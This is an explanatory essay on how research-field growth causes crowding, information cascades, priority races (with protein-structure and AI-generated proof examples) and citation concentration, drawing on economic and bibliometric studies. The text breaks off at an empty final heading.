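# Crowding, herding and duplicated work in fast-growing research fields

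## Why an added researcher can lower the return to the others

A research field is a group of people who work on related problems and share methods, journals, equipment and teachers. When a field grows, its total output usually grows too, but seldom in proportion. Each newcomer adds results and can also raise or lower what the other researchers get for their effort. Economists study this as part of the theory of economic growth, and philosophers of science study it as a question about how a community should divide its work. Both groups address the problem that a sensible choice for one researcher can be a poor one for the field.

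Growth can bring five separate costs.

- Crowding: so many researchers work on one problem or method that an added one contributes less than they would elsewhere. A tenth team trying to speed up the same algorithm may find few gains left, while a neighbouring algorithm has had no attention at all.
- Herding: researchers choose a topic because others chose it, and not on their own evidence about its promise. A doctoral student who takes up a topic only because the last five students in the department did so is herding, even if the topic happens to be a good one.
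- Duplicated work: two or more teams produce the same result, and the repeat adds little evidence or understanding (a repeat that tests whether a result holds is replication, which is another matter). The economists Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, give the example of two researchers who, each unaware of the other, discover the same improvement in inkjet printing.
- Competition for rival inputs, meaning resources that one researcher's use takes from another. An hour that a supervisor spends with one student is an hour that no other student gets.
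- A literature in which good work is harder to find. Someone with time to read 200 papers a year covers a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000 and a fiftieth of one that publishes 10,000.

These problems can occur separately. A field can be crowded even if every member weighed the evidence carefully and reached the same correct conclusion about which work was promising. Duplicated work requires only two people, so it also happens in tiny fields. A public list of current projects might prevent some duplication without adding any time for supervision.

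Unlike a small field, a large one can also maintain shared software and instruments, train people whom any group can hire, and settle on a common language so that one team can use another's results without translating them. Heikkilä, Ali-Vehmas and Rissanen (2022), in *The Link Between Standardization and Economic Growth*, list similar benefits for technical standards: critical mass in a young technology, codified knowledge and lower transaction costs. They also list the risk of settling on one technology too early. An added researcher may therefore raise the return to the others, lower it, or do some of each, and the net effect has to be measured.

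### The research production function

Growth economists express the effect of numbers in one equation:

new ideas = c × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers working at a given time, A is the stock of ideas already found, and c is a scaling constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how the existing stock affects new work. It is positive if researchers gain from earlier ideas, which economists call standing on shoulders, and negative if the loss of easy discoveries outweighs that gain. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how output responds to the number of researchers when the stock of ideas is fixed. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output, but if λ is below 1, output rises less than proportionally, which is the stepping-on-toes effect.

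Jones and Williams used an equation of this form, with research spending in place of a headcount. They attributed a λ below 1 to duplicated work. This can be accidental, as with the inkjet printers, or deliberate, as when firms competing for the patent on a more powerful computer chip knowingly run parallel programmes.

Suppose λ is 0.5, so that output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, and choose units in which 100 researchers produce 10 results a year. Then 400 researchers produce 20, and the average falls from 0.10 results each to 0.05. If one more person joins, the 401 researchers produce about 20.025 results. The newcomer's share is about 0.05, the same as everyone else's, but the field's total has risen by only 0.025. The other half of the newcomer's share comes from what the first 400 would otherwise have had. In general, a fraction 1 − λ of a newcomer's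 share comes from the other researchers, and people deciding whether to join have no reason to count that loss.

There can be too little research even when λ is well under 1. Jones and Williams fitted their model to American data and compared research spending in a market economy with the amount that would be best for society. In their main illustration, the market spends 6.6 percent of output on research. The best share is 11.1 percent with λ at 0.5, and 6.5 percent, almost exactly the market's share, with λ at 0.25. Inventors capture only part of the value of what they invent, and in this model that discourages research more than toe-stepping encourages it. The comparison covers whole economies and commercial research, so it does not show whether any one academic field is too big.

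The size of λ is not well known. Most estimates come from statistical fits between measures of research input, such as spending or the number of researchers, and measures of output, such as patents or total factor productivity (the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain). *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.56, most of them from patent data. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some signs that journals had favoured certain results. Estimates were higher in studies that counted research labour and lower in those that covered only rich countries.

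Jones and Williams used a different method and got a higher estimate. In their model, λ equals the measured rate of return on research, times research spending as a share of output, divided by productivity growth. They used what they considered low values for the rate of return (30 percent) and the spending share (2.2 percent). With productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year, these gave a lower bound of about 0.5. They distrusted an earlier estimate of 0.2 partly because it relied on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century.

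A field needs four times as many researchers to double its output if the exponent is 0.5, and 32 times as many if it is 0.2.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain that better statistics alone will not close that gap, because often nobody knows which input to count. For chess programs, one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one simply because it starts from almost nothing. Spending is hard to interpret because part of a doubled budget goes to higher prices for the same inputs. Changes in patent law also shift patent counts for reasons that have little to do with research. Erdil and colleagues report that many real data sets cannot even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured input had no effect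 on progress. Such an effect almost certainly exists, but the data are often too weak to detect it.

Such exponents can be sensitive to outliers. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) examined money per researcher, not the number of researchers. It related grants to published articles among 3,142 natural scientists and engineers in Québec and found an exponent of 0.32, which rose to 0.92 when 60 outliers were dropped.

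λ can also be low without researchers getting in each other's way. Erdil and colleagues point out that the marginal researcher may be less productive than the average one. A field that hires its most able people first would then have a λ below 1 even with no duplication. A shortage of instruments or supervisors would have the same effect. The exponent is best read as the combined effect of several drawbacks of growth and some of its benefits, with a wide margin of error.

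### Kitcher's division of labour

The production function also treats researchers as one pool and leaves out how they divide themselves among the available methods. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates that division with a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a single chemist has better odds with X-rays. All the chemists are rational, so they all use X-rays, and in Kitcher's story they still haven't found the structure.

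Kitcher gave each method a return function: the chance that the method succeeds, given how many people use it. This chance rises as more people use the method, then levels off at a ceiling. Once a method is close to its ceiling, another researcher adds almost nothing, and the community may do better by sending that person to the less promising method. Kitcher supposed, however, that individuals compete for a prize that goes to whoever finds the structure, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A researcher using method A will then switch to B only if B's chance of success, divided by the number who would then be using B, exceeds A's chance divided by the number now using A.

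Suppose three researchers each choose one of two methods. Method A has a 0.50 chance of success if one person uses it, 0.58 if two do and 0.60 if all three do. Method B has a 0.19 chance of success if one person uses it. Researchers who use the same method split the credit for it.

If all three use A, each can expect 0.60 ÷ 3 = 0.20 of the credit. Anyone who moved to B alone could expect 0.19. So nobody moves. Yet with two people on A and one on B, and with the two methods succeeding or failing independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.42 × 0.81), or about 0.66, against 0.60 when everyone stays. (Kitcher simplified his algebra by assuming that the two methods cannot both succeed. On that assumption the figure would be 0.77, and the case for splitting up is stronger still.)

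The third user of A raises its chance of success by 0.02 but receives a third of the expected credit. Moving would lower that person's expected credit by 0.01 and raise that of each of the two remaining colleagues from 0.20 to 0.29. This is purely crowding, because no one in the example is mistaken about the odds or imitating anyone.

A small change would also reverse the example. If B's chance were 0.21, somebody would switch methods out of self-interest. Kitcher mainly wanted to show that such self-interest can divide labour better than a high-minded devotion to the best method, because a shared prize makes a crowded method less attractive. For methods whose chances of success rise quickly with effort and then level off, he found that prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to those maximum chances. If one method's maximum is 0.6 and the other's is 0.3, then 90 chemists divide into about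 60 and 30, and nobody gains by switching.

The argument fails for methods that need a critical mass. A researcher who switches to such a method alone achieves almost nothing, so nobody wants to be first, and a large community can stay entirely on one method however ambitious its members are. Kitcher's solution was to have a laboratory director move a whole group at once.

Kitcher's model assumes that researchers know each method's odds of success at every level of staffing, which no real researcher does. Kitcher replied that people do have a rough sense of when a method has too many or too few followers, and that his numbers idealise that sense. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg have criticised the model, and the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative, the epistemic landscape, in which scientists must learn the payoffs of different approaches by exploring. Kitcher's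 model establishes that individually sensible choices can leave researchers badly divided among methods, but not how often this happens.

### Information cascades

Researchers who are unsure of the odds have a reason to watch one another. If a capable colleague has chosen method A, perhaps that colleague knows something. Two 1992 papers independently showed how this reasonable thought can go wrong: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An information cascade begins when a person who has seen the earlier choices does best to follow them, whatever their own information suggests.

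In a simple example of the mechanism, researchers choose one after another between methods A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Before choosing, each researcher runs a small private test that points to the better method 70 percent of the time. Each also sees what the earlier researchers chose, but not their test results.

1. Ann's test favours A. She chooses A.
2. Bob's test also favours A, and he chooses A. (Had it favoured B, the two tests would have cancelled out, and he would have gone with his own. So his choice reveals his result.)
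3. Carol's test favours B. She can work out that two tests favoured A, which outweigh her one, and she chooses A.
4. Dan knows that Carol would have chosen A whatever she found, so her choice tells him nothing. He faces the same two results for A that she did. He chooses A too, and so does everyone after him.

The field gains no new information after the second person, even though nobody here is lazy or conformist. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives the probability that such a cascade is correct as p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the probability that each test is right. For p = 0.7 this is about 0.84, so roughly one cascade in six settles on the worse method, whether ten people follow or ten thousand. If the researchers had shared their test results instead, the majority among 101 of them would have favoured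 the better method more than 99.9 percent of the time.

In Banerjee's own, more extreme illustration, a hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone initially favours restaurant A by 51 to 49. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information and the first person's cancel out, so the second person falls back on the slight initial preference and chooses A, and so does everyone after them. Because the second person ignores their own information, the people behind them can't learn from it, a harm Banerjee called a herd externality. Banerjee also cites academic researchers who pick a "hot" topic as an example of such behaviour, but gives no data.

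Sensible convergence can look like a cascade from outside, because everyone ends up on one method in both cases, but it rests on more evidence. When researchers publish what they found and newcomers weigh it, each arrival can add to the shared evidence, and late arrivals have good reason for confidence. In a cascade, the researchers who follow Ann and Bob add no evidence, however many of them there are.

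That makes a cascade easy to overturn. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasionally making a test result public, assuming tests that are right 75 percent of the time and a slightly different rule for ties. With no public results, the line was in a correct cascade by the thousandth person in 81 percent of cases. An average of one public result per thousand people raised this to 86 percent, and ten raised it to 98 percent. One more result of that quality would hardly change an agreement that already rests on a large body of shared evidence.

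Their best-documented example is tonsil removal, which doctors performed on millions of children without support from controlled studies. In England in 1938, the rate in some regions was half the national average and in others three times as high. The only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion. This fits a cascade, but it would also fit ordinary local training.

Cascades need particular conditions. In the simple model, people make an all-or-nothing choice, and no one's private evidence is overwhelming. If people can choose by degrees, for instance by giving 60 or 80 percent of their time to a method, their choices can reveal much more of what they know, and the 2021 review describes cases in which a cascade then never forms. Scientific papers contain evidence as well as show what somebody chose to work on, so a newcomer who reads them closely is in a better position than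 Carol, unlike one who looks only at how many people work on a topic.

Popularity can itself be a good reason to adopt a method. Banerjee distinguished his account from an older one, in which some activities become more worthwhile when others do related things, as when a shared tool improves with every user. The number of researchers using a method therefore does not show whether they are in a cascade, have reached a well-founded consensus or share a useful tool. To find out, one would have to know what the newcomers had seen when they chose the method, and whether contrary evidence of their own would have changed their minds.

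## Protein structures: racing to publish first

Kitcher's chemists all wanted the structure of one important molecule, and whoever found it got the credit. Structural biologists compete in a similar way to determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and the team that publishes a shape first gets the larger share of the credit. In Kitcher's model, competition for credit affects only which method people choose. In practice, competition may also affect how carefully they work, since a team that fears being scooped (beaten to publication of the same result) has a reason to stop early.

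In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) looked for that effect. It would be very hard to measure in most fields, because researchers would need to know which teams were working on the same problem, how long each spent on it, and how well each did the work, judged separately from the topic's importance. Structural biology has an archive that provides all of this information.

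### What the Protein Data Bank records

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 150,000 by 2018. Since the late 1990s, most journals have required authors to deposit a structure there before they publish it. Hill and Stein studied structures solved by X-ray crystallography, which were the great majority. To solve a structure this way, a scientist grows a crystal of the protein, largely by trial and error, then passes X-rays through it and records the resulting pattern of spots. The scientist then builds a model of the atoms and adjusts it until it fits the pattern. Spending more time on the crystal or the fit can give a better structure, and the scientist decides when it is good enough.

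Each PDB entry gives the dates of the X-ray experiment and the deposit. Hill and Stein measured how long a project matured by the time between these dates, although this leaves out the slow work of growing the crystal. The PDB also groups proteins by their chemical sequence, which shows when two teams have solved the same one. A deposited structure stays hidden until its release, usually around publication. Hill and Stein counted a priority race whenever the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's was released.

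They took three measures of quality from the archive:

- Resolution is the finest spacing that the X-ray data can distinguish, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 Å, individual atoms stand apart. Above 4 Å, their individual positions mean nothing.
- R-free is the mismatch between the model and the tenth or so of the data that the scientist set aside while building it. A perfect fit scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
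- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an implausible angle, which usually means a mistake.

The PDB calculates or checks all three, so authors cannot flatter their own work. Hill and Stein combined them into one index.

### How importance leads to haste

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may take up the same project. Each first decides how much to invest in getting it started, for instance in growing a crystal, and a larger investment gives a better chance of success. A scientist who gets started then chooses how long to let the project mature, without knowing how far the other has got. The expected reward at that point is

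P × Q(m) × e^(−rm) × [π × winner's share + (1 − π) × loser's share]

P is the project's potential, the value of a perfect job. Q(m) is the quality reached after time m, which rises with m at a slowing rate. The term e^(−rm) discounts later rewards, and π is the chance of finishing first, which falls as m grows.

Because P multiplies the whole expression, importance alone gives nobody a reason to hurry. But it attracts entrants, because both scientists invest more in a project that promises more credit. This makes a rival more likely and waiting riskier, so both scientists stop sooner.

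Suppose a team can spend six months on a structure and reach a quality of 0.8, or spend a year and reach 0.9. The first team to publish gets full credit for the quality of its structure, and the runner-up gets half. With no rival, taking the year is better. Now suppose a rival is certain to be working on the same protein. Two teams that take equally long are equally likely to publish first, and a six-month team publishes before a one-year team 80 percent of the time.

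If both take a year, each can expect credit of 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.675. Either could raise that to 0.72 by switching to six months, so both hurry. Each then ends up with only 0.60, and the field has a worse structure. Doubling the potential would double every figure, so neither scientist would choose differently. Their choices do depend on the chance of a rival. On these numbers, a scientist who put that chance at 10 percent would take the year, and one who put it at 72 percent would take six months.

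### Testing the model

Hill and Stein measured a project's potential by predicting how highly its paper would rank by citations in its first three years. To keep the measure independent of how the project turned out, they used only facts available before anyone had solved the structure: the type of protein, the organism, the gene, and the number of earlier papers about the protein. The predictions explained about 18 percent of the variation in actual citation ranks, so the measure is rough. The sample was 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein.

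Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, among structures from universities and companies. The high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, on a base of about 6 percent. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, compared with a usual time of 1.8 years, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Some of this could be because less careful scientists choose high-potential proteins. Among projects by the same lead scientist, the quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, but the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

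Important proteins might also have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which predicts difficulty well, reduced the quality gap by only a tenth. Hill and Stein's better test used the structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Only 19 percent of their structures led to a paper, against 83 percent of the others, so they had much less to gain from coming first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their structures should have fallen with rising potential as steeply as it did for other teams.

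Structure quality fell much less steeply with a protein's potential in the group that faced less competition. From the difference between the two groups, Hill and Stein estimated that competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months. For low-potential proteins, quality was about the same in both groups.

The structural genomics groups are an imperfect comparison. They tended to choose smaller, simpler proteins. The quality of their structures was also somewhat lower for proteins with more potential, either because they cared a little about publishing first or because important proteins are harder in ways that size does not capture. The estimate of 0.4 assumes that any such hidden difficulty affects both groups equally.

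However, structures that had actually been in a race were only about 0.02 standard deviations worse than the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that recorded races are a poor measure of that fear. This is plausible in a secretive field, but it means that the archive's evidence that competition lowers quality rests on indirect comparisons.

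Hill and Stein therefore added a survey experiment, which 309 structural biologists completed. Those who read about a hypothetical project that would appear in a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for those who read about one headed for a middling journal. In a separate question, people who were fairly sure they had a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for people who were fairly sure they had none. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six kinds of check. Answers from 8,237 researchers across a wider range of fields showed a similar pattern, although a project's importance raised the expected competition most in structural biology. The projects were imaginary, and fewer than a tenth of the people contacted for the wider survey responded. Still, the answers support the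 one step that the archive cannot show directly, which is that fear of a rival makes people hurry.

The loss of quality can matter in drug design, where a rule of thumb is to use structures with a resolution of 2.5 Å or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35 percent of the university and company structures missed the resolution threshold and about 45 percent missed the R-free threshold, though racing is only one possible reason.

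### The bill for solving structures again

Other scientists later improved many of the hurried structures. Hill and Stein found that replacing each first structure with the best version deposited since recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. But the improved versions were expensive and arrived an average of 3.1 years after the originals.

Publishing early and improving later wastes work if the next person can't build on what was published. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley's 1960 survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird. If Sibley had published a year earlier with half the species, somebody could have added the rest without repeating anything. A crystallographer usually can't do this. Suppose a careful team needs a year to reach 2.5 Å, and a hurried one stops after six months at 3.0 Å. Anyone who wants the better structure must then grow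 a new crystal and spend the full year, so the field spends eighteen months on a structure that could have taken twelve.

In that example, the extra work is the six months spent on the hurried structure. Hill and Stein applied the same reasoning to the whole archive by counting the repeat structures and multiplying by the cost of a first structure. For that cost, they relied mainly on a report commissioned by the PDB, which estimated that replicating a structure costs about $120,000 in 2024 dollars, and they tried values from $80,000 to $160,000. Their strictest count included only the 18,963 repeats that fully improved on the original's quality and were not part of a race, while their loosest included all 54,816 repeats. The resulting total ranges from $1.5 billion, using the lowest count and cost, to $8.8 billion, using the highest.

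The lower part of that range is easier to defend. Only 20,420 of the repeats outside races improved quality, so the loosest count includes more than 30,000 that did not. Some of those may have been useful replication, or may have been done to answer a different question about the same protein. Even the strict count includes some repeats that better equipment would have prompted anyway, however careful the first team had been. Hill and Stein acknowledge that a first structure can make the next one cheaper. On the other hand, their figure leaves out the harm from waiting years for a usable structure. They offer it as an order of magnitude. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

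### What a scooped team loses

How much haste makes sense depends on how much a team loses by coming second. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), compares winners and losers in 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, which involved about 5 percent of all projects in the sample. In each race, both teams had deposited a finished structure before the other's became public, so the loser would have been first without the winner. The outcome was almost unpredictable, with little-known laboratories both beating famous ones and losing to them.

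Being scooped did much less harm than it would in a winner-take-all contest. Scooped projects were 2.6 percent less likely to reach publication and nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten top journals. Their papers received 21 percent fewer citations, which left the scooped paper with 44 percent of the pair's total. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers appeared, since the difference was only 4 percent among papers in the same journal. Some journals now promise not to hold a recent scoop against a paper.

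Being scooped had a larger effect on the careers of novices than on those of veterans. Overall, scooped scientists' later work received 20 percent fewer citations than the winners' later work. The gap was 34 percent for novices and 16 percent for veterans.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen. The scientists were far too gloomy.

| | Scientists' estimate | PDB data |
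|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a scooped project still reaches publication | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by a scooped paper | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the chance of being scooped by the share of citations lost gives a rough expected loss. This is about 16 percent of a paper's citations based on the scientists' own estimates, but about 0.6 percent based on the data.

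Scientists have good reasons for at least some of the rush. The 3 percent figure covers only the months after submission, and a team that spends another half-year on its crystal could also be scooped during that time. The 0.6 percent figure leaves out the damage to later work, which a doctoral student has good reason to fear. The model also predicts some haste among people who judge the odds perfectly, as in the worked example, where both scientists knew about the rival and still hurried. Accurate figures might persuade some teams to slow down, particularly those working on proteins that few others want, but would not remove the incentive to publish first.

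Some teams learned they had been scooped early enough to avoid simply duplicating the published work. Teams scooped after their X-ray experiment but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams scooped later. They tended to add further structures and to write more about what the protein does.

### What races are good for

Races also have benefits that neither study puts a value on. Competition can make people work harder and disclose results sooner. A rough structure is often enough to show how a protein works, so an early one can be very valuable. The rapid release of the spike protein's structure from the virus that causes COVID-19 helped vaccine developers, who would have gained little from a more precise structure that came too late. Hill and Stein decline to say how much competition science should have.

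Their model does suggest that rivals are most useful while teams are still trying to grow a crystal. Growing one is uncertain, so several teams trying at once make it more likely that one will succeed. Once a team has its crystal, the rest is mostly steady work, and a second team adds little. Early crystallographers had a custom that suited this well, usually leaving a protein alone once someone had announced a crystal of it. The custom kept teams from rushing one another, but it became too hard to enforce as the field gained competitors and unsolved structures became scarcer.

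### A race between checked proofs

The most obvious danger of rushing a mathematical result is getting it wrong, and a computer can now remove that danger. Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Both proofs came with Lean versions.

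The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both are sums of the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. The two proofs establish that no such limit holds for the permanent.

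Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compared the two proofs. Anthropic's earlier proof was stronger. It showed that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as an exponential of (log n)^(4/3), while OpenAI's proof had the exponent 5/4. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar on a first reading.

A second protein structure helps to confirm the first, but a second proof added almost no evidence that the theorem was true, because Lean had already checked Anthropic's proof. The second proof could still add understanding if its ideas turn out to differ. Otherwise it is duplicated work, much more clearly than most repeat structures in the PDB are. The timing does not show that either company cut its work short.

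Racing can still do harm when the results are sure to be correct. Ten weeks earlier, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, had published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but objected to AI companies using those problems as benchmarks. As 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains, the medallists regard solving problems as a means to understanding. They complained that companies had rushed to announce some solutions without writing them up properly, drawing out the new ideas or citing earlier work, and that this had led to serious disputes over credit and plagiarism. They also worried about students, who learn to do research by working on problems.

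The medallists are describing a shortened maturation period. In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), the mathematician Sang-il Oum says that mathematicians usually keep thinking about and improving a finished paper, then explain it in talks, and that announcements of AI solutions have largely lacked this. None of the PDB's quality measures has an equivalent for mathematical proofs, because a Lean check passes clear and unreadable proofs alike.

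Some checked proofs are too long for anyone to read. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Anthropic's models produced in November is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

Researchers who use AI can still do the slow work of checking and clarifying a result. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a faster method for a classic network problem, connecting every point using links with the lowest total weight. They wrote that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas and that they had then checked, simplified and clarified the argument themselves.

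Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, disputes that hard-to-read proofs are a new problem. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that the proof of one famous classification theorem already took decades and thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. On this view, mathematicians can work out together what an AI's proof means after it appears, as they have done with human proofs.

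That reply is stronger in mathematics than it would be in crystallography. Someone who wants a clearer proof can start from the published one without repeating the whole discovery, much as an ornithologist could have added species to Sibley's survey. The reply is weaker against the complaint about credit. Later authors can add a missing citation, but by then the attention may have gone to whoever announced first, and making a proof understandable doesn't earn anyone priority.

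## Large scientific fields: the same papers stay on top

Racing affects a result before publication, and a field's growth can also affect it afterwards, because every new paper competes with the others for the same readers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans looked for the effects of that competition in 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. The papers come from the Web of Science, a database that sorts research into 241 subjects. Chu and Evans treated each subject as a field and measured its size by the number of papers published in it each year.

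Chu and Evans predicted that large fields would be slow to change their canon, the small set of papers that a field cites most and treats as its foundation. They gave two reasons to doubt that the canon would change faster in large fields, even though more papers mean more chances to overturn an established idea.

The first is overload, since readers can cover only a shrinking share of a growing field in the same time. Chu and Evans argue that overloaded readers and reviewers stop judging each paper on its merits and classify it by how it relates to papers they already know. This makes them less likely to publish, read or cite an idea that doesn't fit anything familiar. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of a famous paper, which gives that paper another citation.

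The second is that new ideas interfere with each other's spread. In a small field, a good paper can gain attention gradually, as people cite it and their readers find it in the reference lists. Chu and Evans compare the process to dropping sand on a pile. When the grains fall slowly, one can sometimes set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides disrupt one another and none goes far. This interference could hold back new papers even if readers judged everything they read fairly.

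### What changes as a field grows

Chu and Evans measured the inequality of citations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper gets them all. The coefficient reached about 0.5 in the largest fields, similar to income inequality in the most unequal countries.

| Share of the field's citations | 10,000 papers a year | 50,000 | 100,000 |
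|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% of papers | 1.5% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Top 1% of papers | 8.6% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| Bottom 50% of papers | 43.7% | just over 20% | just over 20% |

"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) measured how stable the canon is by ranking each field's 50 most-cited papers every year and correlating each ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means one year's order did not predict the next. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the very large fields, papers in the top 1 percent received as many citations each year as the year before. Annual citations to papers just below that group fell by about 17 percent a year, a rate that halves them in under four years.

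New papers were also less likely to ever reach the top 0.1 percent of their field, even for a single year, if they came out alongside many others. The few that did rose quickly. Using papers from 1980, Chu and Evans estimated that a successful paper took a median of nine years to reach the top in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field with 100,000. (Few fields, if any, were that large in 1980, so the second figure is probably an extrapolation.) They take the quick rise as evidence that papers in large fields no longer rise gradually, since less than a year leaves little time for people to find a paper through other papers' references. In Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), Chu describes such success as socially predetermined, not scholarly.

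The last measure, disruption, is meant to show whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it. It uses three groups of later papers:

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the study but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite its references but not the study. Suppose ten later papers cite a study, six of them without citing its references, and another 40 cite only the references. Then D is (6 − 4) ÷ 50, or 0.04. That is a high score, because most scores are close to zero and 0.0256 was enough to put a paper in the top 5 percent.

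Chu and Evans estimated that 49 percent of papers had a positive disruption score in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 27 percent in fields with 10,000 and 13 percent in fields with 100,000. Across the same field sizes, the share of papers in the top 5 percent for disruption fell from 8.8 percent to 3.6 percent and then 0.6 percent.

The larger fields have a smaller share of highly disruptive papers but a larger number of them. Those last percentages work out at about 88 a year in the smallest of the three fields, 360 in the middle one and 600 in the largest, so a hundredfold increase in papers goes with roughly a sevenfold increase in highly disruptive ones. That would be an exponent of about 0.4, within the range of economists' estimates of λ, although it counts papers instead of researchers and mixes different fields and decades. Taken at face value, this is a strong stepping-on-toes effect,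 but large fields still produce new ideas.

### Size or age?

Fields usually get older as they grow, so age might explain why the same papers stay on top. A young field may try many approaches until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, and then grow because those ideas work. In that case, the canon would be a cause of the growth. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot directly rule this out.

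They separated the effects of size and time statistically. After adjusting for the calendar year and for lasting differences between fields, they found that a tenfold increase in annual papers raised the correlation between successive top-50 lists by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. This separation is possible because fields do not grow at a steady rate. In biochemistry and molecular biology, the correlation between size and year was only 0.32, and the top-50 list was still more stable in years with more papers.

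After adjustment, a hundredfold increase in field size adds about 0.18 to the correlation, much less than the headline rise of 0.49 (from 0.25 to 0.74). Well over half of the headline difference may therefore come from the passage of time or from differences between fields. Chu and Evans made this adjustment for the stability of the top 50, but reported no equivalent for disruption.

Some of what remains could be chance. If citations arrive independently, a paper that averages 9 a year will typically get about 3 more or fewer in any given year, which is a third of its average. For a paper that averages 900, the typical variation is about 30, or 3 percent. The most cited papers in a small field will therefore change rank more often, even if researchers' opinions of them stay the same.

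Changes in how individual authors cite are harder to attribute to chance. Chu and Evans followed the same electrical engineers over time and found that they cited differently as the field grew. When the field published ten times as many papers a year, a given citation was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1 percent and about two points less likely to go to one in the bottom half. The field's current size mattered far more than its size when an author entered it, so the shift was not simply a new generation citing what its teachers had taught it. The change is modest, but it is the best evidence in the study that the number of papers published affects how people choose what to cite.

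Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, found a similar pattern in the open database OpenAlex. The top-50 lists of successive years grew more alike in every discipline they examined. The papers that together collect 80 percent of a year's citations became a smaller share of the literature, and their average age rose by almost five years in nearly every discipline.

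Houssard and colleagues then simulated a literature in which papers gain citations partly through random discovery and partly because others have already cited them. When the simulated literature grew exponentially, old papers kept their influence and new ones lost it. Growth alone could therefore explain this pattern, without changes in journals, careers or search engines, but the simulation does not prove that growth was the actual cause.

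They also found that the proportion of papers with no citations after two years has fallen in every discipline, which fits poorly with the idea that new papers are neglected. Longer reference lists could explain the fall, since they increase the total number of citations. But most new papers evidently find some readers, even if few displace the established ones.

### What a stable canon can mean

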